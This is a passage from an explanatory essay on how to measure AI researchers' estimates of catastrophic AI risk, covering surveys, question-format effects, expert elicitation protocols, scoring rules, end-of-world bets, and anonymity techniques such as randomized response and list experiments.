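The answers were also free text, which one researcher sorted into categories by hand over a summer. Responsible AI UK acknowledges that this involved subjective judgment. For instance, one reader might classify a worry about "losing control" as existential risk, while another might classify it as a technical failure.

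### Newer surveys with different questions

More recent surveys have produced alarming figures, but none can simply be treated as an update to ESPAI's median. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. The panel estimated that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual.

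The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold in 2005. An expert could expect several such disasters from AI and still think extinction very unlikely. Experts also revised their answers in rounds, so the final answers are closer to all-things-considered views than to 272 independent impressions.

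In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, though judging by ESPAI, it had already done so by 2023.

A preference about policy, like a signature on an open letter, tells us little about someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 20% might still oppose a slowdown because he expects less careful developers to take the lead. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two different policies, and more people would probably agree to a slowdown that every country joined than to one that their own country began alone. How well the majority represents the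 field also depends on who was invited and how many replied. At ESPAI's response rate, a bare majority of respondents would be consistent with nearly any level of support in the field.

### How far surveys of authors represent lab staff

The warnings of September 2026 mostly came from people at frontier labs. ESPAI provides little evidence about what their colleagues think, because its invitations go to people who have recently published at certain venues. Some lab researchers publish there often, but many engineers who build the largest models never publish, and labs keep much of their research secret.

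AI Impacts found in 2023 that the median estimates of respondents in industry and in academia were both at least 5%. "Industry" is much broader than the frontier labs, since banks, carmakers and chip companies also employ people who publish on machine learning.

Even an extreme difference of opinion inside the labs would barely change the overall median. Suppose 100 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 worked at frontier labs and all gave 30%. If they had all said 0% instead, the median would have moved down by fewer than four percentiles and would still have been 5%. So ESPAI neither supports nor undermines Coxon's claim that fear is common among senior lab staff.

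The lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were less skeptical of explosive AI progress than the academics were, so the two groups may differ in how worried they are. If lab staff also see more danger in such progress, a survey of mostly academics will understate lab staff's worry. But people who expect faster progress may also expect larger benefits.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns. In June 2026 it was inviting staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI to take an anonymous survey, and planned to publish a report. The questions are about what concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and where employees can take them. The answers could show how common the pressures Coxon described are. AIWI's description of the survey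 doesn't mention estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

A survey like this also has a harder selection problem than ESPAI. It is openly about concerns and barriers to raising them, so employees with a complaint have more reason to take part than contented ones. But fear of their employer could keep the most worried people out. AIWI tries to reassure them by making every question optional, including the name of their company, and by advising them not to use a work device or network. To keep out impostors, it also plans to include small questions that only an insider could answer and to monitor metadata about how people complete the survey. The same page promises "no metadata collection", and employees nervous enough to need that promise might notice the inconsistency.

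## How the form of a question changes the probability given

A researcher who answers sincerely and anonymously can still give a number that misstates her belief. Many people work out a percentage only when asked, so the question's wording, examples and answer scale can all affect the number they give.

In Grace's surveys, AI researchers' forecasts depended on the form of the question. In 2023 her team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when that would be true of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

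*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on her first survey, describes a subtler case. Some researchers gave the year by which an event would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely, while others gave its probability within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve, but the wording affected the answers to every prediction question. The team averaged the two versions, which gives a usable figure for the group but doesn't show which version came closer to what anyone believed.

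### Rounding, and the two meanings of 50%

People usually answer in round numbers, especially 1, 5 and 10%. For unlikely events, this can cause a large relative error. Rounding 0.2% up to 1% multiplies it by five, while rounding 48% to 50% hardly changes it. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace writes that she wouldn't be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% really meant tiny fractions of a percent. Correcting those answers would leave ESPAI's 5% median unchanged, because they would still be below it. But the 5% may itself be rounded from anything between about 3 and 7%, since people with credences in that range would probably answer 5%.

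Someone who answers 50% may mean "I have no idea" rather than a probability of one half. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined an unexpected spike at 50% in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. They concluded that some people were using the number this way, as they would the phrase "fifty-fifty". The spike vanished when the researchers replaced the open question with a scale that listed the possible answers.

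A few people who say 50% because they have no idea can distort an average. Suppose 90 researchers average 5% and ten others say 50% for this reason. The mean for all 100 is 9.5%, nearly double, although the median hardly moves. This may be one reason why ESPAI's means are so much higher than its medians, though some respondents surely meant 50%. Hinton's remark that a good outcome was "Kinda 50-50" could likewise be an estimate or a way of saying he didn't know.

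Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty-Fifty”?*, studied how to redistribute the excess 50% answers across the scale. Redistribution can correct a group's results, but a follow-up question is more useful for learning what any one person thinks. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. Interviewers could ask any researcher who says 50% the same follow-up question.

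### Anchors and categories

An *anchor* is a number that pulls later estimates toward it, even if it is irrelevant to the question. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A journalist who mentions Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% before asking for a p(doom) will probably get a higher answer than one who mentions the odds of dying by lightning.

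The probability people give also depends on how a question divides up the possible outcomes. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems". People who saw the full list gave that last category about 8%. When the psychologists deleted several of the other causes, its share should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%, largely overlooking what the list left out. By the same logic, a question that separately lists AI takeover, AI-designed pandemics and automated war would probably produce a higher total than one that lists only "AI".

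People also tend to start by giving every category an equal share of the probability. ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of AI has five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so an equal share would be 20%. For a yes-or-no question about whether AI will cause extinction, it would be 50%. The medians on the two kinds of question were similar and far below 20%, so the number of categories doesn't seem to have had much effect on ESPAI's result.

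### The "1 in X" experiment

The largest known effect of question format on extinction estimates comes from a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the team changed two things. It first showed people the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

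| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X" | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Both estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, or powers of ten.

The lower answers are not obviously closer to what people believed. They are near the figure given for a newborn becoming president, as anchoring would predict. They are also hard to defend, because the chance of an extinction-threatening asteroid impact alone is very roughly one in a million per century. But the original 5% may have been an artifact too, since people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99. Many of these respondents probably had no settled estimate before they were asked.

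*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives another reason to distrust tiny probabilities, since the argument behind one may be wrong. Suppose an argument implies a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, and you would put the risk at 1% without it. Your overall probability should be about 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, almost all of it from the chance that the argument is flawed. The same reasoning lowers estimates near certainty. If an argument for a 99% risk has a 20% chance of being flawed, and you would otherwise say 10%, your overall estimate should be about 81%.

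Because the format and the examples changed together, the experiment can't show which caused the fall. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone who wants to convey a slight risk might therefore choose a smaller probability when writing it as 1 in X, though this effect seems far too weak to explain a 600,000-fold fall. An experiment with four versions, pairing each format with either common or rare examples, could separate the two causes.

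Grace doubts that the result transfers to AI researchers, for several reasons:

- A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and feels that she should enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. It is hard to see how she would get to 5.
- Many respondents gave 10% or more. If 5% is a confused way of writing a minuscule number, it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean.
- People who have thought a lot about the subject should have come across other rare events and cut their estimates. In ESPAI they gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than people who had thought less.
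- In October 2025 she knew of only one observation of the effect. Even if it is real and common, the "1 in X" answers might not be the more reliable ones.

Her point about whole numbers is strong for someone with a definite, tiny credence, but weaker for someone who only feels that extinction is "unlikely" and picks a number that sounds right. The comparison with people who have thought more about the subject is also questionable, because worry leads people to think about it. AI researchers use probabilities at work, so the format probably affects them less than it affected the public. Nobody has measured how much less, and even a tenfold fall would leave ESPAI's 5% at 0.5%.

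A replication among AI researchers would be cheap and very useful. A reader of *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggested that interviewers first ask for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then have people narrow it down. The replication could also test this method.

### The gap between experts and superforecasters

Karger's 2023 report is better known for its tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting near-term events. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%, about an eighth as high. These estimates predate ChatGPT, so they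 are weak evidence of current opinion.

The experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same format, so wording can't explain the gap between them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Selection probably contributed to the gap, since 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

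The organizers also asked participants to predict one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of experts who predicted most accurately put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 32%. Among superforecasters the figures were 0.4% and 7%. The paper suggests that people who predict others well plausibly understand opposing arguments best. However, people tend to overestimate how many others share their views (the false consensus effect), so anyone with an unusually high estimate would probably predict the group badly even if they understood every argument.

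By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. On four questions about AI test scores and mathematics, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

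The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters repeatedly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert's estimate for a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI advances slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it advances rapidly.

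### A structured interview, step by step

Specialists in *elicitation*, the craft of getting people to state their credences accurately, have developed procedures that counter many of these problems. An interviewer might proceed like this with one researcher:

1. **Define the event.** They agree on "a permanent loss of human control over the future, or human extinction, caused by AI before 2101". The test of a good definition is that two people who knew the whole future would agree on whether it had happened.
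2. **List evidence both ways.** She writes down reasons for and against before giving any number, so that she doesn't merely defend her first guess. Past cases are hard to choose. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* mentions attempts to use animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, neither of which is a close match.
3. **Get the extremes before the middle.** The interviewer asks for the lowest and highest probabilities she could imagine holding after a year's study. She says 1% and 25%, then gives 8% as her best estimate. Had she started with 8%, it would have been an anchor, and her range would probably have been too narrow.
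4. **Split the question into conditional steps.** She gives a 70% chance that AI surpasses humans by 2100 and, if it does, a 10% chance that they permanently lose control or die out. That makes 7%. She adds 3% for routes that need no such AI, such as people using weaker systems to design a pandemic, for a total of 10%.
5. **Check coherence.** The interviewer points out that 8% and 10% differ, and she settles on 9%. Asked for the same risk as 1 in X, she says 1 in 500. The interviewer explains that 9% is about 1 in 11 and asks which she would stand by, and why.
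6. **Discuss.** She reads other researchers' estimates and reasons, preferably without names, so that nobody defers to the most famous person.
7. **Answer again in private.** She can now change her mind without losing face. The interviewer keeps both answers, because the earlier one is closer to her independent impression and the later one to her all-things-considered view.

Splitting a question into steps can introduce errors of its own. If a catastrophe requires five steps that each have an 80% chance, its probability is about 33%. Someone who understates every step by ten points gets 17%. People may also forget routes to catastrophe that bypass these steps. So the interviewer should compare the product with the direct estimate rather than assume the product is right.

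### The Sheffield protocol, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's method

Three established procedures handle groups of experts, and they differ mainly in how they turn individual answers into one.

| Procedure | What the experts do | Where the group's answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | Judge privately, then discuss with a facilitator | The experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them |
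| IDEA | Judge privately, discuss, then judge privately again | The organizers average the final answers, usually with equal weights |
| Cooke | Judge the main question and a set of test questions | The organizers give more weight to experts who did well on the test |

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is the best of the three for learning what individual researchers privately think, because everyone answers alone before and after the discussion. The agreed Sheffield figure may not match any participant's own estimate, and a confident speaker can pull it toward their view. Organizers can also keep the private answers from the Sheffield procedure, but only those given before the discussion.

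The mathematician Roger Cooke designed his method to find accurate answers to technical questions, such as how safe a nuclear plant is. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organizers already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a middle value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth is above it. Cooke scores these answers in two ways.

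*Calibration* measures whether the truth falls where the expert said it would. On 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below her low values, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above her high values. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might find five in each group. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The first result scores 1 and the second about 0.00014.

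*Information* measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. A forecast that next year's sales of AI chips will be between one dollar and a quadrillion dollars will be right but useless.

An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration is below a cutoff. Calibration can vary by a factor of thousands, while information usually varies by a factor of a few, so in practice calibration matters far more, and an expert can't make up for being badly overconfident by giving precise answers.

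### Whether accuracy carries over to extinction

These procedures improve answers that can be checked. When Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, estimates generally improved after discussion. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation. The case for Cooke's weights is more disputed. Robert Clemen found in 2008 that they had no clear advantage over equal weights on questions not used to set them, but Abigail Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 that Cooke's weights did better in most of 33 later studies.

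Extinction is a much harder case. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford writes that the usual way to judge forecasters is to set a deadline and wait, which is "not wholly satisfactory" if the prediction is that everyone will die. Paying forecasters for accuracy has the same problem.

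Even ordinary small probabilities are hard to check. Suppose events a forecaster calls 1% likely happen 3% of the time. In 100 such forecasts, there is still about a one-in-five chance that at most one event happens, which would make her look well calibrated.

So far, short-run forecasting skill has not shown whose long-run estimates to trust. The most direct test is the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. People can score well on such questions by expecting little change, so the test is a poor way to find out who would foresee an unprecedented change.

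The choice of test questions could therefore decide the result of Cooke's method. The experts in the tournament did better than the superforecasters on questions about AI progress. If that gave the experts 80% of the weight, a weighted average of the two groups' medians for AI extinction would be about 2.5%. If other questions gave the superforecasters 80%, the average would be about 0.9%, even though nobody's belief about extinction had changed.

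Harford sees some promise in forecasting smaller disasters, which people can observe and which might tell us something about larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do this with AI models as the forecasters. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median of four models in September 2026 was a 6% chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050, compared with 2% from the human experts. The best models now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists as an open problem how much their accuracy falls on less traditional ones. The four models' estimates already differ by a factor of five, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

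## Techniques that reward or protect an honest answer

Even a researcher who understands a question may distort her answer or give it without much thought. Economists have designed payments that make the honest answer the most profitable one, and statisticians have designed surveys that hide what any one person believes. Both approaches have had some success on other subjects. Payments have an unusual problem when the subject is AI catastrophe, because nobody could collect them after human extinction.

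### Proper scoring rules

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that pays forecasters the most, on average, when they report the probability they actually believe. Some natural-looking formulas reward misreporting. One such formula pays a researcher r dollars if an event happens and 1 − r dollars if it doesn't, where r is the probability she reports. If she believes the probability is 30%, an honest report earns her 58 cents on average, but a report of zero earns her 70 cents.

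The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, solves this. It pays 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − r² dollars if it doesn't. If her true credence is p, her average payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²),

which is highest when r equals p. Any other report costs her (r − p)² on average.

Misreporting costs a researcher little when the private and stated probabilities are both small. With a maximum prize of $100, a researcher who believes 10% and says 2% gives up 64 cents on average. One who believes 1% and says 0.1% gives up less than a cent. A researcher who would be embarrassed to say 10% would willingly give up 64 cents to avoid it, so the prize would have to be very large to outweigh even mild social pressure.

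### Why the payment fails for extinction

If the event is human extinction, the researcher can enjoy her prize only if it doesn't happen, so the first half of the formula drops out and her average payment becomes (1 − p)(1 − r²). That payment is highest at r = 0, whatever her true credence, as long as she thinks survival is possible. Someone who believes extinction is 50% likely would earn 37.5 cents on average by saying so and 50 cents by saying it is impossible.

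Other catastrophes cause a milder version of the problem. If AI systems took control but left people alive, money might keep a fraction w of its value to her. Her most profitable report would then be pw / (pw + 1 − p). If her real estimate p is 20%, she would report about 11% if money keeps half its value and 2.4% if it keeps a tenth. The reward always favors a report below her real estimate, so a prize for accuracy could make worried researchers look calmer than they are.

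The wait is a further obstacle, since few people would work hard today for a prize in 2101. Survival until then would also be weak evidence of who had been right. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert's estimate put the chance that humanity survives to 2100 at 97%, and the median superforecaster's put it at 99.6%, so survival would favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

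The tournament's organizers mostly avoided paying for extinction forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller events on the way to a disaster, and predictions of what other participants would say. ESPAI pays its respondents a flat fee, which gives them no reason to lie but also doesn't reward careful thought.

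### Bets paid in advance

A bet on the end of the world can work if the optimist pays first. The pessimist can spend the money right away, and repays it with a premium if the world survives to an agreed date.

Caplan (2017), an economist who considers the fear of AI doom fanciful, published the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky about it. Caplan paid $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans failed to align has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then, even if AI has taken over.

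If Yudkowsky gave the end of the world a probability p, his expected repayment was (1 − p) × $200. Ignoring the 13-year wait, he would break even at p = 50%. But people usually prefer money now to money later. At an interest rate of 5% a year after inflation, $100 in 2017 is worth about $189 in 2030, and the break-even probability falls to about 6%.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a bet with a second opponent, Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. This bet is far more demanding for the pessimist than the first, because he must repay double in under four years.

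| Yearly discount on future money, after inflation | Break-even probability, 2017 bet (13 years) | Break-even probability, 2026 bet (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | Worth taking at any probability | 27% |

Colbourn's bet is therefore decent evidence that he thought doom was likely. It also matches his earlier statement that human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom.

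The 2017 bet is weak evidence of Yudkowsky's private estimate. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation should do that instead, however likely they think doom is, because the bank charges less and couldn't collect after a catastrophe either. A bet like this therefore reveals a credence only if the pessimist has no cheaper way to borrow.

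Yudkowsky had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he jokingly proposed to exploit Caplan's winning record by having him bet on the world's survival. He wrote that the bet did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but added that people might draw conclusions from his feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

One reader thought that if the bet went unpaid, the most likely reason would be that someone forgot or didn't bother. Another pointed out that Caplan was also betting on Yudkowsky's ability to pay, and a third noted that the sums were trivial compared with either man's income.

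Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. That inference holds only for people who think the end is likely and soon. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2030 would expect to repay $450 on average for Colbourn's $250, so she should refuse the bet, and she should not borrow heavily either. Most estimates in the news are of that size or cover a longer period. Extra spending money may also be worth little to someone who expects to die. In an earlier bet with Colbourn, the optimist sent the €10,000 stake to PauseAI, so that it would be spent on preventing the outcome rather than on enjoying the time left.

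A single bet shows only whether someone's credence is above or below a threshold. In principle, advance payment could reveal the number itself. Suppose a researcher whose credence in catastrophe is p states a probability r. She receives 2r − r² thousand dollars now and returns 2r thousand, plus interest, if the world survives to the deadline. Her average gain is 2pr − r², which is highest at r = p. If she states 10%, she gets $190 and returns $200. If she states 50%, she gets $750 and returns $1,000. This is the quadratic score with the payments moved forward, so small lies still cost her almost nothing. It also has the same problems with trust and cheap loans as the simpler bets.

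### Bets on outcomes that people can settle

Forecasters can bet on an earlier step in the argument for catastrophe instead of on catastrophe itself. In August 2026, MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. At those odds, the side betting on fast growth breaks even on average when the probability of such growth is 20%.

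If explosive growth would make an extra dollar worth only half as much, the bet's break-even probability rises to 33%. So the bet suggests that MacAskill's side puts the probability of explosive growth above 20%, and perhaps well above, while the economist Benjamin Moll and his partner put it lower.

Because large sums of money are at stake, this is useful evidence of how powerful the bettors think AI will become, but weak evidence of whether they expect a catastrophe. Someone who thinks explosive growth is likely would make the same bet whether they expected it to end in abundance or in extinction.

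### Guessing what other forecasters will say

If nobody can check a forecast against the outcome, the organizers can compare it with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal scoring* divides forecasters into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. The reasoning is that if the others are skilled and trying hard, the best way to predict their median is to estimate the true answer.

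People could also earn the prize by agreeing on a lazy answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three forecasters who each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if their answers match. They could all put in serious work and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if everybody knows that at least one forecaster always does the work, the others have to do it too to match that person.

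Karger and Monrad's team tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, a second for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third for prizes awarded at random. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did about equally well, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the first group did slightly better than the second.

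In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted how 13 government policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. But skilled forecasters who are predicting one another can agree and still be wrong, and these teams' forecasts of the death toll were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but nearly 379,000 people died. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but some 317,000 people had died by late September.

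A more basic drawback of reciprocal scoring is that it can reward a researcher for reporting something other than her private estimate. If she believes the probability of catastrophe is 30% but expects the other group's median to be 5%, she expects to earn the most by saying 5%. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from others. If she cares about both equally, she will say 17.5%. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she will say about 11%, so a bigger prize moves her report further from her belief.

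The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, so a forecaster's own estimate is also her best guess of the others' estimates. This assumption is false for AI catastrophe, where people know that they disagree. Even in the COVID study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered an anonymous questionnaire afterward said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by their own account the difference averaged only 15%.

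The method is better suited to finding out what researchers think their colleagues believe. Detecting pluralistic ignorance requires comparing those guesses with what the colleagues actually believe. Karger and colleagues found in a 2025 analysis that the strongest believers in AI risk in the 2022 tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. That result can't be applied directly to AI labs, because the tournament's experts came from several fields. One superforecaster who took part recalled meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

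Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a more elaborate design, a market in which people forecast one at a time after seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The organizers then pay each person for how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the final forecast in place of the truth. The last few people get a flat fee because they are too close to the end to be scored fairly. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so nobody earns a score.

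Srinivasan and her or his co-authors prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

The proof assumes that participants start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in the information they have since received, but AI researchers start from different beliefs. The design would also show each participant all earlier estimates, which makes it a poor way to collect independent impressions. Srinivasan and colleagues note that there have been few experiments with methods of this general kind, and that the results were mixed.

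### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at MIT, proposed a way to reward honesty about opinions that nobody can check. He called it the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share who gave it ÷ average share that respondents predicted),

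where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

The formula gives higher scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose the question is "Do you give extinction at least a 10% chance?" If 30% say yes and the average prediction was that 15% would, everyone who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose worried researchers predict that 30% will say yes, while calm ones predict 11%, and each group knows what the other will predict. Each person can then calculate her expected score.

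| Respondent | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Worried, thinks 30% agree with her | 0.70 | −0.17 |
| Calm, thinks 11% are worried | −0.11 | 0.03 |

Both expect to do best by telling the truth, although they disagree about what the survey will find.

The incentive can reverse if worried researchers think very few colleagues share their worry. Suppose they think only 5% of their colleagues are worried, while calm researchers still predict 11%. A worried researcher would then expect a score of about −0.75 for "yes" and 0.06 for "no", so she would do better by hiding her worry. The truth serum could therefore fail in the workplaces where pluralistic ignorance is worst.

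Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method in 2012 on a subject that scientists have good reason to lie about. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States an anonymous survey about ten questionable research practices, such as leaving out studies that didn't work, and 2,155 responded. Because the survey was anonymous, the team could not pay individuals for honesty. Instead, they told one group that the size of a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice would depend on how truthful the answers were, and promised the other group a donation without that condition.

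With the incentive, the share of respondents who admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and the share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted rose from 27% to 35%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, but so few people admitted it that chance could explain the difference. The incentive changed little for several practices that most respondents thought defensible, as one would expect if few people had been lying about them.

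The respondents read that an algorithm published in *Science* would judge their truthfulness, and they received a link to the article, but they did not see the formula. The experiment therefore shows that telling people you reward honesty can increase admissions. It is less clear whether the formula had any effect.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec also asked respondents how many of their colleagues had engaged in each practice, and how many of those would admit it. A survey of AI researchers could easily use the same method to get another estimate. If 20% of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and respondents guessed that only half of the people with that view would say so in a survey, the implied share would be 40%. That figure is only as reliable as the guess, but a gap that large would at least show that researchers think their colleagues hold back.

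### Randomized response

When fear is the main obstacle to an honest answer, protecting respondents may work better than paying them. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner invented *randomized response*, which lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer, even to the interviewer.

Suppose each researcher privately tosses a coin twice. If she gets two heads, she answers "Is your estimate below 10%?" Otherwise she answers "Is your estimate at least 10%?" She has a 75% chance of getting the second question, and she reports only "yes" or "no" without revealing which question she answered.

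If a share s of the researchers have estimates of at least 10%, the share who say yes should be

0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.5s.

If 40% of 500 people say yes, then s = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30%.

An employer who saw one researcher's "yes" could not be sure she was worried. On these figures, a "yes" would raise the chance that she is worried from 30% to about 56%, so she could still plausibly deny it. A "no" would lower the chance to 12.5%.

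This protection makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, the typical error from chance, is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a direct question to the same 500 people. The survey would need nearly 2,300 respondents to match the direct question's precision. Making the draw closer to even protects people better but reduces precision further. If the chance of drawing the second question were 60%, the standard error would be about 11 points.

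### List experiments

A *list experiment* hides the sensitive answer in a total. The organizers randomly divide researchers into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a conference paper this year" and "I have worked with robots". The other group sees the same four plus a fifth, "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction." Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them.

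Because researchers were assigned to the lists at random, both groups should agree with the same number of harmless statements on average. Any difference between the groups' averages comes from the fifth statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of researchers agree with the fifth statement.

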